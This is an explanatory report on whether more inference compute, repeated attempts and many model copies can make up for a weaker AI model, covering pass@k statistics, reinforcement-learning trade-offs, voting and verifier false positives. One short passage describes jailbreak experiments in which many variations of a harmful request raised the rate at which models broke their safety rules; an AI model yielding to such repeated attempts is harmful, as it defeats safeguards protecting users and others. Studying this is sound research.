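# Can more inference compute and more copies make up for a weaker AI model?

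## Better models, more thinking and more copies: the terms of the question

People can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable either by building a better model or by giving an existing one more computing power when they use it, through longer runs, repeated tries or many copies working at once. For years, nearly all the progress in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, came from better models. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, recent improvements have come increasingly from refinements made late in development and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. If extra computation can raise performance, someone with a great deal of it could perhaps get by with a second-best model. How far that is true depends on a few distinctions.

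### Training, inference and the chips they share

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the model predicts text from an enormous collection, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the model's errors. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to good outcomes. Training compute is the computation used in both stages, which the developer carries out once per model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

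Inference means running a trained model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one. It writes them one at a time, each depending on those before it. The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses to produce it, so a million tokens from a small model take less computation than a million from a large one. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the total computation a model uses when it runs, and every new task requires more of it.

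An instance is one running copy of a model. The hard part of adding instances is finding machines to run them on, since copying the weights is easy. Instances of the same model share the same training and differ only in their instructions, the text they have processed since they started, and the randomness in how each picks its next token. Many instances now run as agents, which means that software around the model lets it use tools such as a code editor or a web browser and work through many steps without a person prompting each one.

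"Better model" needs a definition too, since any model's score depends on how much inference it gets. Here, model quality means how well a trained model does with a fixed, modest amount of inference. This is close to ordinary practice. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says it typically picks one level of spending and reports every agent's score at that level. METR adds that this number is less useful when scores keep rising at high spending, and a weaker model would have to rely on those gains to catch up.

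Training and inference draw on the same hardware. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes specialised chips as the most important physical input to both, and reports that leaders at most major AI companies want more of them than they can get. Using more chips to run a weak model therefore leaves fewer to train a better one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had capped customers' usage at peak hours and was scheduling training around those hours to save money.

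Chips are not perfectly interchangeable between training and inference, though. Large pre-training runs benefit from having their chips in one place, while inference spreads more easily over many sites, as Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Chips also drop out of frontier training within a few years of release but remain in wide use afterwards. Older or scattered chips may therefore be poorly suited to training a leading model but perfectly good for running one.

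### Three ways to spend more inference

Suppose someone has a fixed model, a hard task and a hundred times the usual budget of tokens.

One option is to make more attempts. For example, a hundred instances can each try the task independently, and then a vote or a verifier selects an answer. A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Without a reliable way to select a correct answer, having one among the attempts may be of little use.

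Another option is a longer run, in which a single instance gets a hundred times as many tokens and can use them to reason at greater length, try things out, notice mistakes and go back. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) divides this option into "sequential" scaling, which improves an answer through rounds of revision, and "internal" scaling, in which the model adjusts how long it reasons to the difficulty of the problem. The broader term "serial scaling" covers both.

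The remaining option is a team of many instances that divide the work or share what they find. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies flat teams, in which nobody assigns tasks. Each agent has its own workspace and can post notes to a forum that all the others read. Other designs appoint one agent as manager. Teams and repeated attempts both count as parallel scaling because many instances run at once. But a hundred separate attempts produce a hundred candidate answers to choose from, while a team of a hundred produces one joint effort. Wang and colleagues describe a larger team as changing what a single sample is, not adding samples. The joint effort may be better than any member could manage alone, or it may suffer because all the members settled early on the same bad idea.

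People who build such systems freely combine the three. For example, they can run several teams in parallel, give each a long session and keep the best result. The distinction still matters because it affects how long an answer takes. Each step in a long run has to wait for the one before, so adding chips does little to speed it up. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, makes this point in a Stanford lecture (Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*). He says that serial reasoning is eventually limited by latency, the wait between posing a task and getting a usable answer, while methods such as voting and picking the best of many attempts finish sooner but gain less from each unit of compute.

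### The leader and the compute-rich follower

The rest of this report uses two hypothetical actors. The leader has the better model, while the compute-rich follower has a weaker model and more compute to run it on. Either could be a company, a government or an alliance of both.

The follower's advantage depends on the ratio of its inference compute to the leader's, because the leader can run extra inference too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the follower has ten times the leader's inference compute, but its model needs thirty times as much inference to match the leader's on a typical task. Across all its work, the follower can then do a third as much as the leader at the same standard. But on one task that it cares about intensely, it can use three hundred times the leader's usual inference and do better. Ord similarly observes, in discussing regulation, that someone might scale up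 inference by a very large factor for a few important tasks and operate at the level of a stronger class of model on those tasks alone. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the follower needs a few results or enough for a whole economy.

The question bears on power because model weights are a file that a thief can copy or a developer can publish, while chips are scarce physical goods that a government can count, tax or stop at a border. If added inference readily replaces model quality, the owner of the most chips is in the stronger position, and a rival's lead in models is worth less than it appears. Ord argues that guarding weights also matters somewhat less in that case, since whoever steals them must still pay to run them. If added inference replaces quality poorly, a modest lead in models may confer an advantage that no number of chips can offset. Brown leans towards the view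 that inference readily replaces quality and tells students that inference capacity is strategically undervalued, but adds that securing weights "still matters enormously".

Chips matter even between actors whose models are equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation, compares AI systems to virtual employees. It argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's computing capacity, could deploy proportionally more of them, however individual models ranked. This argument assumes that the employees are equally able. Using more copies to make up for a weaker model is harder, because each copy is less able. Ten mediocre analysts are worth far more than one excellent analyst for some jobs, but worth nothing for others.

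### Reach, price and time

"Can inference substitute for model quality?" combines three questions, about capability, budget and time, that can have different answers in the same case. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, come close to separating them in *Position*. They argue that inference can narrow the gap between the best models and those just behind, and that developers who assess danger increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time.

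Let L(x) be the score that the leader's model reaches on a task after spending x on inference, and F(x) the score of the follower's model. Dollars or chip-hours are better units for x than tokens, because the two models' tokens may differ in cost. The leader has the better model in the sense that L(x) is higher than F(x) at the same modest x. To match the leader's score, the follower would have to spend some larger amount y for which F(y) is at least L(x).

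Reach is whether any such y exists. If the follower's curve flattens out below the level it needs, no budget is enough. If y does exist, the price is the cost of spending it, and the ratio y/x is the exchange rate between inference and quality on that task. The full price also includes the cost of checking answers, which can exceed the cost of producing them when the checker is a human expert. Time is how long the follower waits. The curves do not show it, because the same y can be spent on two hundred short runs in parallel or one very long run.

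Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader's model can find a flaw in a piece of software in a single run of five hours and 10 million tokens. The follower's model finds it in 2% of such runs. If the runs succeed or fail independently, two hundred of them give about a 98% chance of at least one success. They use 2 billion tokens, but with enough chips to start them all together and an automatic test to recognise a working result, the follower still has its answer in five hours. Now suppose instead that the weaker model succeeds only by working two hundred times as long in a single run. It still uses 2 billion tokens, but at the same speed it takes a thousand hours, or about six weeks. That may be acceptable for a vendor tidying up old code, but it is too late for a defender whose network is already under attack. If the weaker model can never recognise this kind of flaw, neither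 more runs nor longer ones will help.

### From game search to agents

The idea that more computation at the time of use can substitute for better training is older than language models. Brown came to it through poker, as part of a Carnegie Mellon University group whose program Claudico lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. Claudico's successor, Libratus, used computation during play to work out a strategy for the particular hand, and beat a team of professionals in 2017. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paired a trained network, which proposed moves and estimated who was winning, with a search procedure that called the network thousands of times to look ahead. Ord notes that the network alone played at a professional level, but with search it was far beyond any human.

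Games suit this treatment because their rules specify exactly which moves are possible and who has won. Language has no such rules, and the early methods for language models were cruder. In 2022 researchers showed that asking a model to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", improved its answers. Others had models answer the same question many times and took the most common answer. DeepMind's AlphaCode, introduced the same year for programming contests, took repeated attempts furthest. It generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem, discarded those that failed the example tests printed with the problem, grouped the rest by how they behaved and submitted at most ten.

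OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made long runs the main focus of attention. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that performance improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. The model learned to try approaches, catch errors and change course within its own chain of thought, without a separate search program like AlphaGo Zero's. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as implicit search. For a programming olympiad, OpenAI still used the older technique of generating many candidate programs, in this case with a version of o1, and submitting a selected fifty per problem.

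Runs have lengthened quickly since then. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours; by 2026, agents with suitable software around them worked for days or weeks. Token use has grown with run length. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a rule of thumb for software and cybersecurity work: an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's.

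The number of instances that could do such work at once depends heavily on which model they run. Jason Li estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones (listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*).

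## Repeated attempts: how the chance of success grows

The simplest way to use extra inference compute is to have a model try the same problem many times. How much this helps depends mostly on the share of attempts that succeed.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in a fraction p of its attempts. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

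1 − (1 − p)^k

The average of this quantity over a set of problems is called coverage, or pass@k. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 4 | 17 |
| 2% | 35 | 149 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 598 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | about 30,000 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

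The rates of 17% and 0.5% come from real problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The paper shows three problems from one benchmark that Codex solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts.

When p is small, a model needs roughly 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success, so a model with half the success rate needs twice as many. If the leader's model succeeds in 2% of attempts on a given problem and the follower's in 0.01%, the follower needs about 200 times as many attempts for the same chance of solving it.

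Independence is a reasonable assumption when all the instances get the same instructions and work separately. They share the same gaps in knowledge, but p already reflects that. If a model usually misreads a problem, p is low for every copy.

A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so p is rarely exactly zero. With unlimited attempts, even typing at random would eventually produce a correct program. But if p is one in a trillion, no realistic budget covers enough attempts to make success likely.

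### Estimating coverage

The obvious way to measure pass@100 is to draw 100 answers to each problem and see whether any is right. This gives only a yes or a no per problem, and the result depends a good deal on luck. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 answers per problem and used them to estimate coverage for every k up to 100. If n is the number of answers drawn and c the number that are correct, their estimate for one problem is

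1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one.

Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the earlier formula instead gives a figure that is too low on average. Suppose one of ten answers is correct and we want pass@5. A random five of the ten include the correct one exactly half the time, so the estimate is 50%. The earlier formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, because it in effect picks answers with replacement, so the same wrong answer can take up several of the five places.

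Neither method provides much information about budgets far larger than the number of answers drawn. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives the example of two problems with success rates of 0.1% and 0.001%. In 256 attempts, a model will most likely fail every time on both, so the problems look equally hard. With 4,096 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the easier one and a 4% chance of solving the harder one.

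Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 programming problems in their benchmark with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. The best setting for temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, depended on the number of attempts. For one small version of the model, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A model set up to do well on its first try may therefore be a poor choice for a thousand tries.

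### Weaker models with thousands of attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known large-scale test of repeated attempts. It used five sets of problems: school-level word problems, harder mathematics problems, formal proofs, programming contests, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs reported in public software projects. On the first four sets, two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where an attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made 250 attempts at each problem.

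OpenAI's GPT-4o beat these models on every set when each had one attempt, but with enough attempts all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. Later coding agents have solved more than 56% in a single attempt, so the result is now useful mainly for showing how much repetition added.

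The comparison favors the weaker model in two ways. The stronger system had only one attempt, though its owner could have paid for more. The 56% also includes every issue for which any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer fixing a new bug may have no such tests, and would then have to choose among the attempts some other way.

Even so, a few extra attempts were good value. With the same agent software, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

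Which model did better for a fixed amount of computation depended on the task. The smaller Llama covered more of the word problems, mathematics problems and formal proofs, while the larger one almost always covered more of the programming contest problems. Brown and colleagues also noticed that, within a family of models, the curves of coverage against the logarithm of k had similar shapes but different starting points. Where that holds, a weaker model needs roughly the same multiple of the stronger one's attempts to reach any given level of coverage.

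Repeated attempts greatly raised very weak models' success rates on problems they had a small ability to solve, but made no measurable difference where that ability was missing. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, solved 0.27% of the harder mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. But no model in the Pythia family, including one 75 times as large, solved any programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training.

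### Why the average improves more slowly than any single problem

On any one problem, each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Yet average coverage over a benchmark usually improves much more slowly, following something close to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the remaining shortfall by the same proportion. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

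This happens because problems differ greatly in difficulty. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems whose success rate per attempt is well above 1/k and failed on those well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with a success rate below 1/k. As k grows, the easy problems get solved and the average depends increasingly on the hardest ones. The chance of failing each of these still falls exponentially with k, but slowly, because its success rate per attempt is tiny.

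For example, suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unsolved share after k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave about 9% of problems unsolved, a hundred leave 1% and a thousand leave 0.1%. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the shortfall eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). They also prove the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this kind of tail of hard problems. (Their measure of the shortfall is the negative logarithm of coverage, which is nearly the same as the unsolved share once coverage is high.)

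The theory also explains an exception. In experiments that tried many variations of a harmful request to get models to break their safety rules, the success rate for most models rose with the number of attempts along a power law. It rose faster for Llama 3 8B because that model had no tail of requests that it almost always refused.

Real benchmarks have a larger share of very hard problems than the even spread in the example. Levi (2025), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted a similar model to the mathematics results of Brown and colleagues and found an exponent of about 0.35. At that rate, halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 700 times as many. A follower with a hundredfold advantage in attempts could reduce its unsolved share to about a fifth of what it was. That is a large gain, but the follower would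 still fail many problems on a benchmark with many very hard ones.

Levi's model also includes a ceiling, the share of problems that an AI model could ever solve. For three small AI models, the fitted ceilings are between 93% and 100%. But another model Levi uses, in which later attempts increasingly duplicate earlier ones, fits the same data about as well with ceilings between 80% and 95%. So even when a curve matches the data over 10,000 attempts, we may not be able to tell whether the remaining problems are very hard for the AI model or impossible.

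### Better at one attempt, worse at a thousand

So far p has been fixed for a given model and problem, but training can raise it on some problems and lower it on others. This matters especially for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers can be checked automatically.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models tuned in this way with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its tuned version at 128 attempts. Later papers call this reversal "pass@k inversion".

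Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. A small test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) is consistent with this. The test used 29 school-level problems that a model had got wrong before the training and right afterwards. The untuned model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

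Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that coverage falls, rather than staying the same, because the training program uses so few attempts per problem. In Zhou's experiments, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the program compares them with one another. If p is 1%, all eight fail about 92% of the time, and the program has no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights and makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can lose a rare correct approach before it is reinforced enough to last.

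Zhou trained a model with 7 billion weights on olympiad-level mathematics and measured the share of test problems it solved. "Anchored" is a modified training method that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems the base model failed in all eight trial attempts.

| Attempts | Base model | Ordinary tuning | Anchored tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
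| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

Ordinary tuning more than doubled accuracy on a single attempt but slightly reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Zhou found that the losses were concentrated in problems the base model rarely solved but could solve with repeated attempts. Anchoring prevented most of these losses.

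Liu (2026) argues in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that some trade-off is unavoidable under certain conditions. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model has a fixed stock of strategies, and training only moves probability between them. If each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any change that raises average one-attempt accuracy must lower the success rate on some problems. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies that do worse than average overall, the base model must outperform the trained model at some large number of attempts, k. These conditions are demanding. Liu gives an example in which a strategy that works on nearly all problems takes probability from specialised ones without lowering the success rate on any problem. Because the proof assumes that the stock of strategies is fixed, it cannot show whether training can teach a new one.

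### How large is the effect?

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, with another language model as judge. By this measure, a tuned model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. But guessing cannot fully explain the reversal, because Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

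Yang's statistical objection is more damaging to the original claim. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so two curves can cross on a graph by chance. Yang re-tested nine publicly available tuned models under the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a crossover that met the paper's standard of evidence, and that result did not hold after correction for the number of tests. The length limits also distorted the results. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of one base model's answers and 12% of its tuned version's, which explains part of the tuned model's apparent lead.

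With a much higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion weights did show genuine crossovers, while two with 7 billion did not. The two smaller models were 8 and 11 points ahead of their base model at one attempt, but only 2 points behind at 128. The whole loss arose because each tuned model never solved 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once, and solved only about a dozen that the base model never did. On the lost problems, the tuned models tended to repeat one wrong answer. Tuning could also have opposite effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. The base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after tuning the count was 105 for one and 0 for the other.

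Yang then trained several models from a single base model and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four models trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they still solved 10 to 17 fewer of the 3,000 problems. The evidence that the base model had overtaken the trained one was firm in only one of the four cases. A fifth model, trained to imitate written solutions, stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts.

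Other training methods can avoid the loss. Zhou's anchored model beat its base model at every k measured, although Liu's theorem would allow a reversal beyond 256 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of models. Inversion therefore looks like a common but usually mild side effect of one way of training. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights answering self-contained questions, so it may not carry over to the largest models or to agents that work through many steps.

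### What this means for a follower

A lead from reinforcement learning shrinks quickly as both models make more attempts, which matters more to a compute-rich follower than whether the curves eventually cross. In Zhou's results, one attempt by the ordinarily tuned model was worth between 4 and 16 attempts by the base model. The leader can repeat attempts too, but this helps it less. To match 64 attempts by the tuned model, the base model needed more than 64 but fewer than 256. A modest advantage in compute could cancel a lead that comes mainly from this kind of tuning, if the follower has a comparable base model and a reliable way to check answers.

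A lead that comes from better pre-training, or from learning new methods, is harder to offset. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by distillation, in which a weaker model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Its coverage stayed above its base model's at every number of attempts they measured. A follower gauging how far behind it is should compare whole coverage curves, because two rivals with the same one-attempt lead may need very different numbers of attempts to catch.

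The follower can also choose a version of its model suited to repeated attempts, which may not be the one with the best one-attempt score. In a single training run by Zhou, stopping after 300 of the 1,000 steps gave the same one-attempt accuracy as the full run and nearly 2 points more coverage at 256 attempts. The follower could also give some of its attempts to the base model, which may still solve problems on which the tuned model keeps repeating the same mistake. Repeated attempts help only if p is large enough, and success rates fall as tasks get longer.

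## Picking the right answer: voting, best-of-n and verifiers

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user usually has to pick one answer without knowing which attempts are right. When Llama 3 8B made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems, at least one attempt was correct for 98% of the problems. The most common answer was correct for only about 43% (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). How much extra attempts help therefore depends on how the final answer is chosen.

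### Voting

In majority voting, a program extracts the final answer from each attempt and returns the most common one. This needs no verifier, but it works only for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and not for essays, since two correct essays will almost never be identical.

Voting can succeed even when most attempts fail, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over twenty other answers. Each wrong answer gets a few per cent of the votes, and the right one wins. If the model is still right 30% of the time but 40% of attempts make the same mistake, that wrong answer will usually win, and adding attempts makes this more certain. The right answer wins 30% of the time with one attempt, about 10% of the time with 100, and almost never with 1,000.

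Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as attempts increase, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, which they call the modal ceiling. To measure it, they had a small Llama model attempt each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 attempts and then hardly improved, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, climbed to 88%. The model was right in more than half its attempts on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of voting's correct answers came on problems that the model usually got wrong. Voting could succeed on those problems because the mistakes were scattered among different answers, leaving the correct answer as the most common one.

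The ceiling is higher on easier questions. On school-level word problems, Llama 3 8B was right 77% of the time with a single attempt and 87% of the time with voting, while coverage was 100%. But voting cannot find the rare correct answers that thousands of further attempts add to coverage, because an answer that turns up once in 10,000 attempts never wins a vote. The leader can also run a few dozen attempts, so voting gives a follower with plenty of compute almost no lasting advantage.

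### Scoring every answer

Best-of-n draws n answers, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring answer instead of the most common one. The scorer may be a reward model trained on examples of better and worse answers, or a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge. This method works for essays and programs as well as numbers, and it could in principle pick out a correct answer that appears only once.

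To do that, the scorer has to rank the one correct answer above every wrong answer to the same problem. This gets harder as n grows, because a larger pool contains more plausible mistakes. With a very large pool, the selected answer scores near the top of the scorer's range, and Iyengar shows that accuracy then approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. If some kinds of mistake also get those scores, more attempts will eventually include them.

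In practice, best-of-n levels off early. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studied 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median accuracy curve came within about 3 percentage points of its best value by the tenth attempt.

Making more attempts can raise coverage while barely improving selection. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had a model with 7 billion weights make 16 attempts at each of 441 hard geometry problems. They trained another model of the same size to estimate the probability that each attempt was right. Their best selection method was a weighted vote, in which attempts with higher estimates counted for more. Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the share of problems on which the system selected the right answer rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

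Success depended heavily on how often the right answer appeared among the 16 attempts:

| Times the right answer appeared | Best-of-16 picked it | Weighted vote picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 15% | 5% |
| Twice | 27% | 14% |
| Three or more | 68% | 76% |

The weighted vote did better overall because it picked the right answer more often on problems with several right attempts. But when extra attempts raise coverage by solving a new problem, the right answer has usually appeared only once, and both methods nearly always miss it.

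Some of these rare right answers are also poorly supported, so a careful judge would have good grounds for rejecting them. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 assess the reasoning behind 195 right answers without telling it which answers were right, and it judged only 12 to be supported. It was probably too harsh, because in about 12% of the rejections the written problem left a fact about the diagram partly unsettled. But Bradley Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found something similar when reading solutions by hand. On competition problems that a Llama model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts, only about a third of the correct answers rested on correct reasoning.

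### How false positives limit accuracy

Some tasks allow an exact check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Bradley Brown also lists hardware simulations, code translation between languages, and low-level programs for AI chips, whose output a tester can compare with a slower reference version's. With an exact check, a system can go through any number of attempts and keep a correct one, so accuracy equals coverage. Sometimes rejecting correct answers does little harm, because the system can draw more.

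Accepting wrong answers, known as false positives, does much more harm. Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and the check passes every right answer but also a fraction f of wrong ones. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- It is right and passes, with probability p.
- It is wrong but passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- It is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

The system discards failures and tries again. Each new attempt has the same three probabilities, however many failures came before, so the chance that an accepted answer is right is

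p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts. Drawing more attempts makes it more likely that some answer passes, but does not make a passing answer more likely to be correct.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | f = 25% | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

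If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right (p) and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers (f), fifty attempts include a right answer 92% of the time, but the system submits a right answer only 51% of the time. A stronger model that is right on 60% of first attempts does better without any checker.

A check that passes a fraction f of wrong answers multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/f. When f is 5%, odds of 1 to 19 (a 5% chance) become 20 to 19. So if the follower's model has a tenth of the leader's odds of being right, the follower needs a check that passes a tenth as many wrong answers as the leader's to be equally reliable.

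The limit applies to any system that treats all accepted answers as interchangeable. A second source of information, such as AlphaCode's grouping of programs by behaviour, can raise the limit.

### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) applied this limit to weaker models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. They tested this on two sets of simple programming problems that each come with a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. They used the basic tests as the imperfect check and the thorough tests to decide whether an accepted program was correct. Most models made 200 or more attempts per problem on one set and 50 on the other.

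The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals, but it passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does damage. They gave one point for a correct program, subtracted points for a faulty one that passed, and ignored the computation used. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. When the penalty was high enough, it was better not to try at all. The best number also depended on the model, and for the Code Llama models it was much larger when the penalty was small.

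False positives become more common in later attempts because most easy problems already have an accepted program, which leaves mainly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their results for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, the tests pass 25% of wrong programs, 58% of the problems are easy, and the success rate per attempt is 87% on easy problems and 13% on hard ones. By the formula above, an accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy problem but only 37% of the time on a hard one. After two rejections, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 97%. The next attempt has about a 15% chance of producing a correct program and a 21% chance of producing a faulty one that passes.

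These experiments used one fixed set of tests for every model, but f can differ between models. On one of the same benchmarks, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtler. This is consistent with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. That share can still be higher for the weak model. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The difference in f still helps the follower somewhat, because its errors are easier to catch than a single value of f for both sides would imply.

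The tests matter at least as much as the models. Most of the effect that Stroebl and colleagues measured came from problems with poor basic tests, so a follower could avoid much of it by using better ones. People wrote the tests in those experiments. Tests written by a model may reject correct programs as well as accept faulty ones.

### When more judges repeat the same mistake

Where no good test exists, a compute-rich follower might try to use its compute to judge answers. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, work out when this can succeed. They first prove that good coverage alone does not make good answers recognisable. For example, a task might have a hundred possible answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad, and a model might produce each equally often whichever one is bad. Nearly every attempt would be good,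 but even a million attempts would contain no information about which answer to avoid. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as running the code or knowing more about the task.

They also prove that if a judge comparing a good answer with a bad one picks the good one even slightly more than half the time, repeated independent comparisons can make the choice as reliable as desired. For example, if each comparison is right 60% of the time, the majority of 41 comparisons is right about 90% of the time.

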